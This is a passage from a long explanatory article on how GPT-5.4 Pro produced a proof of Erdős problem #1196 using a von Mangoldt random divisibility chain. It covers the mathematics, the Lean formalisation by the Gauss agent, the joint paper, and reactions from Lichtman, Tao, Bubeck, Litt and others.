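Only prime powers have a non-zero Λ, so from 12 the chain can divide by 2, 3 or 4. It moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279, to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.442, and to 3 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279 again, because Λ(4) is also log 2. Following each branch down to 1 gives five possible paths:

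| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 1 | 0.108 |
| 12, 6, 2, 1 | 0.171 |
| 12, 4, 2, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 4, 1 | 0.221 |
| 12, 3, 1 | 0.279 |

The primitive set {3, 4} has a total of 0.829, because every path meets it except 12, 6, 2, 1. The set {4, 6} has a total of 0.721, because the path 12, 3, 1 misses it. That path divides by 4 in a single step, so it skips the numbers with two prime factors. Such skips don't affect the proof of #1196, which requires only that no path meets a primitive set more than once.

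The Mertens chain always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it can only take the path 12, 4, 2, 1. The von Mangoldt chain divides by p with probability proportional to log p, so larger primes are more likely, but it doesn't always divide by the largest.

### Why the Mertens chain loses a factor of e^γ

The loss is easiest to see in a random process that builds numbers upwards from 1. The process goes through the primes in increasing order. At each prime p, it multiplies the current number by p with probability 1/p and then repeats the step with p. Otherwise, it moves on to the next prime. The numbers it produces form a divisibility chain, and repeatedly dividing by the largest prime factor retraces the chain in reverse.

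To reach 12, this process must multiply by 2 twice (probability 1/4), move on from 2 (probability 1/2), and then multiply by 3 (probability 1/3). The product is 1/24, which is also the density of the family that Erdős's 1935 argument attaches to 12. In general, the probability of passing through n equals the density of n's family, which is about e^−γ/(n log P(n)) when n's largest prime factor P(n) is large.

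If n is a large prime, then P(n) = n and the probability is about 0.56 times the required 1/(n log n). If n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, the probability is 1/n, almost 14 times the required value. Numbers whose largest prime factor is small get far more than they need, while primes get too little. Giving the primes enough requires multiplying all the mass by e^γ ≈ 1.781, and that factor becomes the bound.

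The Mertens chain gives high layers the right total mass but distributes it badly within them. Each step multiplies by one prime, so the chain visits every layer exactly once and its probabilities over a layer add up to 1, which is close to the Erdős sum of a high layer. In his blog post, Tao traces the poor distribution to a bias in the downward direction, where repeatedly removing the largest prime factor increasingly selects numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected.

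The von Mangoldt chain also uses divisibility relations that the Mertens chain doesn't. From 6, the Mertens chain goes to 2 and never to 3, so, like Erdős's argument, it can't distinguish {3, 6} from a primitive set. The von Mangoldt chain goes from 6 to 3 with probability log 2/log 6 ≈ 0.387.

### Sub-invariant weights

Write w(n) for the weight 1/(n log n), and suppose that every number n above 1 holds a mass of w(n). Now let all this mass take one step of the von Mangoldt chain. The number n receives mass from its multiples nq, where q is a prime power. The amount that arrives from nq is

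w(nq) · Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

A weight is invariant if, for every n, the arriving amounts add up to exactly the weight of n, and sub-invariant if they add up to at most that weight. (Tao's blog post has this inequality reversed.) The proof requires w to be sub-invariant, because otherwise some n could receive more mass than it should hold.

After multiplication by n log n, the claim to prove is that

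log n · (the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q) ≤ 1.

The squared logarithm makes this sum awkward, but an integral can replace it. For any a above 1, 1/log² a equals the integral of u·a^−u over u from 0 to infinity. With a = nq, the sum becomes the integral of

u · n^−u · (the sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+u) over all q).

The sum in brackets is at most 1/u. Replacing it with 1/u leaves the integral of n^−u, which is 1/log n. Multiplying by log n gives 1, so w is sub-invariant.

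The bound of 1/u comes from the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, because the sum in brackets equals −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) at s = 1 + u. Alexeev and colleagues compare ζ with the alternating series

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …,

which equals (1 − 2^(1−s))ζ(s). If η increases with s, then differentiating its logarithm shows that the sum is at most log 2/(2ᵘ − 1), and this is never more than 1/u.

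The remaining step is to show that η increases, and the paper again uses a random quantity. The value of η(s) is the average of 1/(1 + e^−X), where X is a random positive number drawn from a standard distribution, the gamma distribution with shape s. Increasing s has the same effect as adding another independent positive random number to X. Since 1/(1 + e^−X) increases with X, its average increases with s. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translated the paper into Lean. The agents got stuck at this step when they tried to determine the sign of the derivative, and another attempt led to a false inequality. They then turned to the paper's argument.

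The bound with log 2/(2ᵘ − 1) also shows how far below w(n) the arriving mass must be. The mass is at most 65% of w(n) at n = 2 and at most 98% at n = 1,048,576, and the bound approaches 100% as n grows.

### The proof of the theorem

Let A be a primitive set of numbers that are all at least x. The proof first assumes that no member of A exceeds some large number X. Any bound that doesn't depend on X also holds without this assumption, because the Erdős sum of an infinite set is the limit, as X grows, of the sums over its members up to X.

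This step also settles whether an infinite sum converges, which readers of the theorem normally take for granted. By convention, Lean assigns 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so the formal bound would have held trivially for such a sum. Zhang and colleagues report that their system had to add convergence as an explicit assumption. This assumption excludes no primitive set, because the Erdős sum of a primitive set is always finite.

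Next, the proof chooses starting masses so that a mass of exactly w(n) passes through every n from x to X. This is possible if one works from the top down. A number above X/2 has no multiples in the range apart from itself, so nothing arrives from above and it must start with all of w(n). A smaller number receives some mass from its multiples, and its starting mass makes up the difference:

starting mass at n = w(n) − (the mass arriving from multiples of n up to X).

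When x = 10 and X = 30, the numbers 20 and 30 start with their full weights of 0.0167 and 0.0098. The chain moves from 20 to 10 with probability log 2/log 20 ≈ 0.231, and from 30 to 10 with probability log 3/log 30 ≈ 0.323. These moves contribute about 0.0070 to the weight at 10. Since w(10) is 0.0434, the number 10 starts with the remaining 0.0364.

The difference can't be negative, because w is sub-invariant. Even without the cap at X, the mass arriving at n from all its multiples would be at most w(n).

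The Erdős sum of A is therefore at most the total starting mass. For the numbers from 10 to 30, this total is about 0.397, slightly less than the sum of all their weights, 0.417. Proving the theorem requires estimating the total for large x, no matter how large X is.

Every path starts at or above x and descends to 1, so it crosses from the numbers at or above x to those below x exactly once. The total starting mass therefore equals the mass that crosses. Alexeev and colleagues reach the same expression by writing log n as a sum of values of Λ and cancelling terms. They also state a general version, the "cut-capacity inequality", for any downward chain with a sub-invariant weight.

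A step that crosses x goes from some number nq, which is at least x, to a number n below x. The mass that takes this step is Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). Without the cap at X, which can only increase the total, the crossing mass is

the sum over n below x of (1/n) · (the sum over q ≥ x/n of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))).

The inner sum can be estimated with another theorem of Mertens, which states that the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to t is log t plus an error that stays bounded. Since the derivative of log t is 1/t, the inner sum is close to the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) over t from x/n to infinity. Substituting v = log(nt) turns this into the integral of 1/v² from log x to infinity, which is 1/log x. The inner sum differs from this value by at most a fixed multiple of 1/log² x.

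The inner sum therefore has nearly the same value for every n, so the mass crossing x lands on n in proportion to 1/n. About as much lands between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

The last step is to add up 1/n over all n below x, which gives log x plus a bounded error. Multiplying the two estimates gives

(log x + O(1)) · (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x),

which proves the theorem. If every member of A is odd, the chains can stay among the odd numbers, and the limit falls to 1/2 because the sum of 1/n then includes only odd n.

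A participant in the thread on Bloom's page observed that the argument uses two properties of Λ. Its sum over the divisors of n is exactly log n, so the chain's probabilities add up to 1. Its sum in Mertens' theorem grows like log t with no extra constant factor, so the crossing mass tends to 1. In Erdős's argument, Mertens' product theorem introduced the extra factor e^−γ.

### The size of the error

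Nat Sothanaphan used GPT to analyse a variant of the argument and obtained a more precise bound:

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

A term of this size already appears in the last step of the proof, because the sum of 1/n over n below x is very nearly log x + γ. Dividing by log x gives 1 + γ/log x, and the extra term γ/log x is about 0.042 at x = 1,000,000. It falls below 0.01 only when x exceeds roughly 10²⁵.

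These figures may be much larger than the true error. The Erdős sums of the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors approach 1 from below as k grows, and they fall short by far less than 1/log x. Alexeev and colleagues think it natural to conjecture that the error bound can be improved further, although this may require results such as the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote. They also doubt that the von Mangoldt chain is the right tool, because mass that jumps over a primitive set adds to the bound without adding to the Erdős sum.

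### A proof with an exactly invariant weight

Because w is only sub-invariant, the first proof has to add new mass throughout the range from x to X. A weight that is exactly invariant avoids this. Tao conjectured that such a weight exists and George Lowther proved it. Will Sawin and Barreto then independently found the formula. It sets ν(1) = 1 and, for n above 1,

ν(n) = the integral of log n/(ζ(s)nˢ) over s from 1 to infinity.

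To check that ν is invariant, we compute the mass that arrives at n from its multiples. The amount from nq is ν(nq)Λ(q)/log(nq), where the denominator cancels the factor log(nq) in the formula for ν(nq). Adding over q produces the sum of Λ(q)/qˢ, which is −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), so the total arriving mass is the integral of −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)²nˢ).

The factor −ζ′(s)/ζ(s)² is the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Integration by parts moves the derivative onto n^−s and gives the integral that defines ν(n). For n = 1, the integral is the total increase in 1/ζ(s), which rises from 0 at s = 1 towards 1 as s grows. So the arriving mass is 1, which matches ν(1).

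An invariant weight makes it possible to run the chain upwards. The upward chain moves from n to nq with probability

(ν(nq)/ν(n)) · Λ(q)/log(nq).

These probabilities add up to 1 because ν is invariant. A mass of 1 starts at the number 1 and moves upward along the chain. If the mass passing through each proper divisor n/q of n is ν(n/q), then by the formula above, the mass that moves from n/q to n is ν(n)Λ(q)/log n. Adding over q gives ν(n), so by induction the chain passes through every n with probability ν(n).

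The chain–antichain principle now gives

the sum of ν(n) over all n in A ≤ 1

for every primitive set A, with no error term and no condition on the size of its members. Several later runs of GPT-5.4 Pro also reached this inequality.

An error appears only when ν(n) is compared with 1/(n log n). Near s = 1, 1/ζ(s) is close to (s − 1) − γ(s − 1)². Integrating the first part gives 1/(n log n), and the second part reduces it by a fraction of about 2γ/log n. If every member of A is at least x, this gives

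f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

This proves the conjecture again, though the error is twice as large as Sothanaphan's. The same construction with the Mertens chain gives Erdős's bound of e^γ.

The formula for ν depends only on the size of n, whereas the natural formula for a chain that removes one prime at a time also depends on n's prime factors. Suppose the chain divides n by a prime p with probability log p/log n for each time p appears in n's factorization. This chain never jumps over a layer, and Barreto found an invariant weight for it whose total over each layer is exactly 1. But the weight contains a factor 1/m! for each prime that appears m times, so for 24 = 2³·3 the combined factor is 1/6. These factors make the weight too small at some numbers to prove #1196 directly.

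Another participant in the thread explained the difference by looking at how mass arrives at n. In the von Mangoldt chain, the probability of moving from 2n to n is log 2/log(2n) for every n. In the one-prime chain, it also depends on how often 2 divides n, so the probability of moving from 24 to 12 is 0.654, but from 26 to 13 it is only 0.213. The von Mangoldt chain's equation doesn't force its weight to depend on the prime factors of n. Tao agreed, but expected the one-prime chain to have a second invariant weight close to 1/(n log n), perhaps with a much messier formula.

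### Flows, and a proof through odd numbers

Alexeev and colleagues also present the argument as a flow through a network, without random paths or starting masses. The link from each number nq to n carries a flow of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). The flow out of n is exactly 1/(n log n). By Mertens' theorem, the flow into n is the same up to an error of O(1/(n log² n)).

Let D be the set of all numbers at least x that divide some member of A, including the members themselves. If a is in A, none of its larger multiples can be in D, since such a multiple would divide some member b of A, and then a would divide b. So all the flow into a comes from outside D, and the total flow into D is at least f(A), up to a small error.

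Flow can leave D only by dropping below x, because any divisor of a member of D is also in D if it is at least x. The first proof showed that the flow across x is at most 1 + O(1/log x). Inflow and outflow differ by at most the sum of the errors over all n ≥ x, which is O(1/log x), so f(A) is at most 1 + O(1/log x). This version needs only an approximate balance at each number, so w doesn't have to be sub-invariant.

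Another proof uses the revised Banks–Martin conjecture, which the same method later settled. For any fixed k, numbers above x with fewer than k odd prime factors contribute negligibly once x is large enough. The proof groups the remaining members of A by how many times 2 divides them. The members with exactly j factors of 2 are 2ʲ times the members of a primitive set of odd numbers, each with at least k prime factors.

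By the Banks–Martin result, each of these odd sets has an Erdős sum no larger than that of the set of all odd numbers with exactly k prime factors. That sum tends to 1/2 as k grows. Multiplying the members of a set by 2ʲ divides its sum by at least 2ʲ, so the contributions are at most about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. This proves the conjecture in its original form but does not give the 1/log x rate.

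### The model's own version

The output from Price's session already had the bound 1 + O(1/log x) and used the von Mangoldt weights to build a random chain. Heise online's *Creative solution* also mentions this explicit rate. Tao's blog post notes that the notation and framework of the AI-assisted proofs differed slightly from those of the joint paper. The paper organises the argument around invariant and sub-invariant weights, so the same steps can be applied to other chains.

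Tao complained on the thread that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine parts of an argument without stressing the most original ones. The new idea in this proof is the choice of Λ(q)/log n as the probability of each step. The estimates from Mertens' theorem are routine for a number theorist.

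## How the output was checked, formalised and rewritten

Anyone can post on the discussion page for #1196, and Bloom's site does not verify comments, so the argument Price posted still had to be checked. Specialists checked it by reading and rewriting it, and Barreto used software to produce a version in Lean.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 April | GPT-5.4 Pro produces the proof |
| Next few days | Barreto alerts experts, who start to rework the argument on the forum |
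| By about 17 April | The forum has the exactly invariant weight ν, and with it a second proof |
| Late April | Lichtman and Tao have a shorter proof, and Bloom's site lists the conjecture as proved in Lean |
| 4 May | Tao announces the joint paper |
| By 12 May | Bloom's page cites the paper |

Some of these dates are approximate. The date for ν comes from the order of the thread, where the formula appears before the link to Price's chat, which another user continued on 17 April. The status on Bloom's site changed between The Decoder's first report on the result, when formal verification was still under way, and heise online's report in late April that the site listed the proof as verified.

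### A correct proof, badly written

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. The argument turned out to be correct, so his complaint was about the writing. But a reader can't easily tell at first whether a step that doesn't seem to follow is a gap in the proof or just badly explained, and finding out takes the same work either way.

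Checking AI-generated papers is a growing burden on journals. Castelvecchi reports that referees were already struggling to keep up with papers written by people before AI-generated ones began to arrive. Williams told him that several editors of mathematics journals have horror stories about AI-generated papers.

The joint paper helps explain Tao's objection that the output dwelt on routine steps and underplayed the original one. In the paper, the rule for the chain's steps fits on one line, while a routine estimate of a sum over prime powers takes Alexeev and colleagues about half a page. Unless a proof highlights the original step, readers spend most of their effort on the routine ones.

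The paper introduces the rule in its opening section, names the chain and works through the example of 12. It puts the estimates in a separate section of preliminaries. After that, the proof of #1196 takes little more than a page.

Tao's tentative explanation on the forum was that the models are still weak at developing a strategy and building a coherent new narrative, although they have become rather good at explaining narratives that people have already written. That would fit #1196, where nobody had yet written an account of the von Mangoldt chain for the model to follow. The prompt may also be part of the reason, because Price asked for a novel and complete proof but did not ask for it to be readable.

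### Working out what the proof meant

While rewriting the proof, the experts also had to explain why earlier attempts had failed, and they did not get this right at first. Tao first suggested that earlier work had failed because it moved the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI stayed with whole numbers. Another participant objected that Erdős's 1935 argument isn't continuous, since it sorts whole numbers into separate families. If anything, this participant wrote, the old approach was too discrete, because it divided numbers into sets instead of working with functions on them.

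Tao then revised the explanation to say that the earlier proofs had mainly tracked a number's size and largest prime factor, whereas the new ones used all of its prime factors. Lichtman replied that these were exactly his thoughts in different language. His own plan to track the k largest prime factors might have reached the same result as k grew, but with much more difficulty.

Forum participants also found an interpretation of the formula for ν. They started from ten further GPT-5.4 Pro answers, which the research group Arb Research had collected and shared with Tao. Two of the answers built their random chains from random clocks attached to the primes, and Tao thought this construction looked easy to work with. One participant then had Google's Gemini compare the answers with earlier research on random factorisations, particularly the work of Richard Arratia.

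The result was what the paper calls the zeta process. For any s above 1, one can pick a random whole number that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ). At s = 2, the number is 1 about 61% of the time. As s falls towards 1, large numbers become more likely. The clocks link the picks for all values of s so that, as s falls, the number changes only by jumping to one of its multiples. The values it takes therefore form a divisibility chain.

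When the process runs in the other direction, with s increasing, it leaves n at rate log n and moves to n/q with the von Mangoldt probabilities. Multiplying this rate by the probability of being at n, and integrating over s, gives the probability that the process ever visits n. The result is exactly the integral that defines ν(n), which had looked like a lucky closed form but comes from a natural random process. Alexeev and colleagues note that the process was already implicit in several of the Arb Research proofs, but people had to extract it and state it in general.

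### The Lean version

The software Barreto used, Gauss, comes from Math, Inc., a California startup. The company calls it an autoformalization agent, meaning a system that turns ordinary mathematics into formal code. Gauss had already produced most of a formal proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how common the primes are. That proof ran to about 25,000 lines, and people guided Gauss and reviewed key lemmas. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss also helped to verify the densest ways to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, results for which Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal.

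#1196 was a much smaller job. Castelvecchi describes it as a rare case of an AI solution that software could formalise and certify automatically, because only a limited range of mathematics could then be written in Lean. It probably helped that the proof is short and uses classical number theory.

Without a Lean check, the status of an AI proof can stay unclear for months. First Proof, a test of AI on research questions whose answers only the question-setters knew, held a trial run in February 2026. Nearly all the solutions were written in ordinary language, and only one had a Lean check. When Castelvecchi wrote in May, it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

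Anyone can confirm that the formal proof is valid by running Lean's check again, without having to trust Gauss, GPT-5.4 Pro or Math, Inc. Alexeev and colleagues cite a fixed version of the files and name the release of Lean that goes with it. A careful reader would also check that the files add no axioms of their own and don't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This takes one command, which lists everything a theorem depends on.

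The files contain what the paper calls a version of its own proof of the theorem. They establish that the conjecture is true, but they don't verify every line of the text that GPT-5.4 Pro gave Price. This hardly matters for the mathematics, but the evidence that the model itself found a correct proof comes from Lichtman, Tao and the others on the forum who read its output.

### What Lean cannot check

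A person has to check that the statement verified in Lean is the one Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi asked about, because Lean cannot check this.

This had already come up in November 2025, when Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem #124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct, and added that there seemed to be some issue with it.

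That statement came from Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of mostly open conjectures stated in Lean. The collection includes a warning that formalising a statement without a proof is inherently challenging. One reason is that people often notice a mistake in a statement only when they try to prove it and find this impossible or suspiciously easy.

For #1196, Google DeepMind's formal statement amounts to the following: there is a function o, tending to zero, such that for every x above 0 and every primitive set A of numbers that are at least x,

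the sum of 1/(log a · a) over all a in A < 1 + o(x).

The definition of "primitive" looks unfamiliar because it also covers more general number systems. One member may divide another only if the two are "associated", meaning that each divides the other. Two positive whole numbers divide each other only if they are equal, so for them this is the usual definition. The condition x > 0 excludes 0, which Lean counts as a natural number.

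The strict inequality makes no difference either. If a proof gives "at most 1 + o(x)", adding 1/x to the error makes the inequality strict, and the new error still tends to zero.

The Lean statement allows x = 1, and therefore the set {1}, whose Erdős sum is undefined in ordinary mathematics because log 1 is zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the sum is 0 and satisfies the bound. This affects no other primitive set, because {1} is the only one that contains 1, and {1} is excluded when x is larger than 1.

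The same convention can cause a problem when deducing this statement from the stronger theorem in the paper. If o(x) is C/log x for some constant C, which is the obvious choice, Lean evaluates it as 0 at x = 1. The statement would then require every primitive set to have a sum below 1, but the primes have a sum of 1.6366. Choosing the value of o at x = 1 separately, for example as 1, fixes this. That is allowed because o only has to tend to zero as x grows. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that x is at least 2.

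Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent sum, which could in principle hide a counterexample. Erdős's 1935 theorem rules this out, and the formal statement is strong enough to rule it out even without that theorem.

If A is a primitive set of numbers that are at least x, every finite subset of A is also primitive, and Lean adds up finite sums in the ordinary way. Since o(x) in the statement doesn't depend on the set, the same bound 1 + o(x) applies to the sum over each finite subset. The terms are positive and no finite sum of them exceeds that bound, so the full sum converges.

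The formal statement is therefore faithful to the conjecture, but it is weaker than the paper's theorem because it doesn't require the 1/log x rate. Anyone who wants to rely on that rate has to look for it in the statement that Gauss proved.

Informal statements can be wrong too. In Tao's blog post about the paper, the revised Banks–Martin conjecture covers odd numbers with "at most" k prime factors, where the paper has "at least" k. The post's version is false, because for k = 2 and the single prime 3 it would mean that the sum for {3}, about 0.303, is no larger than the sum for {9}, about 0.051. Lean would have exposed this error, because nobody can prove a false statement. It would not catch a statement that is true but easier to prove than the one intended.

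### The joint paper

The eight authors released their paper three weeks after Price's session. Tao described it as a work in progress, released early because of public interest. By then, two of its six main theorems, #1196 and the older result #164, had Lean proofs. The authors planned to formalise more of the theorems and explore further applications before submitting the paper to a journal, so this first version had not been peer reviewed.

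Alexeev and colleagues thank Bloom for running the site and say that many of the key ideas in their paper first appeared on its forum. They used AI-generated proofs as starting points where useful, but wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves.

The paper gives four proofs of the conjecture, which had previously depended on one argument. The proofs share some ingredients, so they aren't fully independent, but an error in one would not necessarily invalidate the others.

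### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao used the case to illustrate three parts of solving a mathematical problem: generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means turning it into an exposition that people can follow and connecting it to past and future work. He wrote that AI tools had made the first two extremely rapid here, while digestion was still slower and needed expert human attention.

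Generation took GPT-5.4 Pro less than two hours, including the write-up. Verification took Barreto, the forum's specialists and the software Gauss at most about two weeks, up to the reports that the proof had passed in Lean. Digestion had been under way for three weeks when the paper came out, and its authors considered the process unfinished. These figures are calendar time, not hours worked.

The last two stages overlapped in this case. Lichtman had to work out what the raw output meant before he could judge it, so the first expert reading was already part of the digestion. The Lean check is easier to separate from digestion because it doesn't require anyone to understand why the theorem is true.

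Physics World reports that David Bessis, a mathematician turned writer, thinks relying on formal checks may reduce what mathematicians gain from proofs, because people can't always follow a proof that Lean can verify. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University similarly told Castelvecchi that the goal of mathematics is to understand, so people need to stay involved. Mathematicians avoided this loss for #1196 by also writing a readable proof, which took work beyond the formal check.

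AI also helped people make sense of the proof. Gemini, for example, searched the literature, though people chose what to ask and what to keep. After the paper came out, a forum user had ChatGPT draw a poster explaining the result. Another user, with help from GPT-5.5, found that the poster described the steps of the downward chain incorrectly and gave the wrong probabilities for the upward chain.

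## What Lichtman, Tao and others said the result showed

The mathematicians who reworked the proof were among the first to comment on its significance. Lichtman's opinion of the mathematics matters most because he had worked on the problem longest.

### Lichtman's response

Lichtman gives the fullest account of his reaction in *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of More or Less, a BBC programme about numbers in the news. He first heard of Erdős's primitive set conjecture, #164, in his last year as an undergraduate, and worked on it in his own time and at night for four years before proving it. He had also been thinking about #1196, and continued working on it for three more years. Then one morning in April he woke to an email saying that an amateur had a candidate solution from GPT-5.4 Pro.

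"I was immediately very skeptical," he told the BBC. The output looked raw and unstructured, but after reading it for about an hour he was sure that it was correct and that the idea was "very nice".

Lichtman was not sceptical of AI in general, and had already asked AI researchers for help with his own plan of tracking the k largest prime factors. On Bloom's forum, he called the optimisation problem behind that plan a "Gordian knot". He had been trying to solve it one prime factor at a time. The von Mangoldt chain avoids the problem by taking account of all the prime factors at once, which he wrote was why the solution was so satisfying to see.

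He told the BBC that he was happy rather than upset, and that he started work on the related problems straight away. He said that a mathematician wants to know whether something is true, and that nobody would ask whether he was upset if a human colleague had solved a problem he cared about. He limited this to "certain problems" where one really just wants the answer.

Noga Alon of Princeton estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems. Now that AI is solving them too, he told Quanta Magazine, he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

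In his best-known comment on the proof, Lichtman drew a comparison with chess. He wrote on X that the main openings had been well studied, but the AI had found a new one that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention" (quoted by Castelvecchi).

In the same post he called the usual first step a "gambit", a chess term for giving up material early for a better position. He described this step as a move from analysis to probability, probably meaning Erdős's use of densities in 1935. The step easily gives a bound, but with a factor of e^γ that the new proof avoids.

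Lichtman used "aesthetics" to mean that the von Mangoldt function looks odd and unmotivated to students when they first meet it. The chain built from it also looks odd. From 12, it is as likely to divide by 4 as by 2, and it never divides by 6. Someone designing a random path down from 12 would more naturally remove the largest prime factor or choose among the prime factors with equal probability.

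Convention seems to explain more than aesthetics does. Number theorists routinely use the von Mangoldt function and are unlikely to find it ugly. But they already had a successful argument from 1935, and few people were building on it. Alexeev and colleagues cite five earlier works in which the Mertens chain is implicit. One is Erdős's paper, and Lichtman wrote or co-wrote the other four. So Lichtman knew the standard opening very well and had helped establish much of the convention he described.

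Lichtman also compared the proof with Erdős's idea of "The Book", in which God keeps the most elegant proof of each theorem. "I would say this is a Book Proof of the result," he wrote on X, as Physics World reports. The remark is high praise for the argument, but it doesn't cover the model's writing or the theorem's difficulty or importance.

In the BBC interview he said that AI could now "provide intuitions like a trusted colleague could". He meant a colleague down the hall who keeps coming up with crazy ideas, some of which turn out to be good. In April he took the AI's idea seriously enough to spend an hour on it, but he believed it only after reading the argument himself.

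The interview later reached Spanish and French readers through BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (7 September) and Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (30 September 2026). The French article presents Lichtman as far from bitter and calls his view of the machine as an ally rare these days.

### Tao's judgement

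Tao also thought that everyone who had worked on the problem had started in the wrong place. They all began with the same standard sequence of moves, he told Scientific American, and so they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". But he drew a more modest conclusion, that the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that there seemed to have been a kind of mental block.

The proof's ingredients support his view. Mertens' theorems and the von Mangoldt function date from the nineteenth century, and Lubell published his argument about random chains in 1966, two years before Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi presented the conjecture in Debrecen. All three could have followed every step of the 2026 proof. Most repeat runs of GPT-5.4 Pro also reached a proof, which would be surprising if the problem were extremely hard.

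Whether this makes the problem easy depends on whether finding the von Mangoldt chain counts as part of it. The rest is routine once someone has thought of the chain, but nobody had in 58 years, and finding the right first step is usually a large part of solving a problem. One could equally say that #1196 was hard for people and fairly easy for this model. Tao's judgement also benefits from hindsight, as he seems well aware. In his blog post on the joint paper, he uses "in retrospect" four times, twice to say that the new approach is natural.

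Tao made the remark about the wrong turn while explaining that #1196 was "a bit different" from other Erdős problems that AI had solved, because "people did look at it". He didn't mean to dismiss the result. A common objection to such solutions is that the problems were open mainly because few mathematicians had tried them. That objection is much weaker here, since Lichtman alone had spent years on the question.

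He also wrote on the forum, as The Decoder reported, that the proof revealed a link between Markov processes and the "anatomy of integers", the study of how whole numbers break up into prime factors. He added that this would be "a meaningful contribution" that went well beyond the one problem. But he called the discovery inadvertent and said that in hindsight one could find hints of the link in older work. People recognised the connection after the model had produced the proof it was asked for.

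By early May Tao was calling what might come of it a "developmental anatomy of integers". Mathematicians usually treat the prime factors of a large number as fixed, much as an anatomist studies organs. In the newer picture, a random process adds or removes primes over time, so the number grows or shrinks. It might begin as 1 and become 5, then 20, then 60. As the number grows, each value divides the next, so at most one of these values can belong to a given primitive set.

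In the blog post Tao claimed only that the work "hints at" such a theory and that it seems worth studying further. He had similarly told Scientific American in April that the result was "a nice achievement" and that its long-term significance was still unclear. The new approach will prove its worth if people who had no part in finding it begin to use it, and three weeks after the proof it was too early to know whether they would.

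### Bubeck and Litt on what language models can do

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, was more interested in what the proof showed about language models. "It is incredible," he told Castelvecchi. A year earlier, he said, people had thought "some fundamental obstruction" might always keep such models from going beyond their training data.

His argument is good, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a language model can never produce anything outside its training data. This proof is a counterexample if it wasn't in that data. Price gave the model no mathematical idea and told it not to search the internet. The experts who knew the literature best had not seen the method before, and Alexeev and colleagues write that it seems to have been overlooked since 1935.

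How much this refutes depends on what "beyond their training data" means. If it means giving a correct proof that nobody had written down, #1196 is a clear example, though #728 was apparently an earlier one, in January. If it means combining known tools in a way that specialists had missed, #1196 is much better evidence than #728, whose proof resembled existing arguments. If it means inventing a concept that isn't a combination of known ones, #1196 doesn't settle the question. The von Mangoldt function, Mertens' theorems and the LYM inequality must all have appeared many times in the training data.

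François Charton, an AI engineer at the California startup AxiomMath, took a similar view of AI's limits. He told Physics World in May 2026 that "theory building" was then completely out of reach for AI. He said models could find surprising relations that might lead to a theoretical breakthrough, but the breakthrough still depended on a mathematician. This fairly describes how the von Mangoldt chain led to Tao's developmental picture. Bubeck, however, thought it was only a matter of time before AI made contributions at the level of the greatest mathematicians on its own.

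Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was much less enthusiastic about the result. He told Castelvecchi that it was "reasonably interesting", which he did not think of the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. He was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics so far and criticised the hype around it. But he was almost as confident about AI's potential, and thought the sceptics were wrong about it.

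These opinions are consistent because Litt judged the results by the standards of mathematics but based his view of the future on what the models can already do. A modest theorem is still modest if a machine proves it, even if it is impressive that a machine could. The models can draw on far more mathematics than any person knows, they reason well, and they don't get tired or discouraged. He was puzzled that systems with these advantages were not already making big discoveries.

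One explanation may be that the models lack something good mathematicians have. Litt called it a possible "secret sauce", but said it was unclear whether it exists, because nobody knows what makes a person good at mathematics. The #1196 proof fits his puzzle. One would expect such a discovery from a system with knowledge of several neighbouring fields and no bias toward the standard approach in any of them, but by that reasoning there should have been many more like it.

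Lichtman and Tao co-wrote a paper that develops the new method, and Bubeck works for the company that made the model. Litt had no part in either, which also makes his opinion useful. Of the four, he praised the result least.

### A reasoned dismissal

David Bessis, the mathematician turned writer who worries that people will learn less from machine-checked proofs, also thinks that even apparent successes of AI in mathematics rest on the misconception that mathematics consists of churning out theorems from given rules. Physics World sets this broader objection against #1196 and OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

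In his view, a true statement with a certificate of correctness is worth little if nobody learns anything from it. According to the same article, mathematicians care at least as much about finding interesting questions as about answering them, and they sometimes have to invent new objects before an answer is possible. GPT-5.4 Pro had to do neither for #1196, because Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had chosen the question and stated it precisely, and the tools already existed. A machine could become very good at this kind of task and still do only a small part of what mathematicians do.

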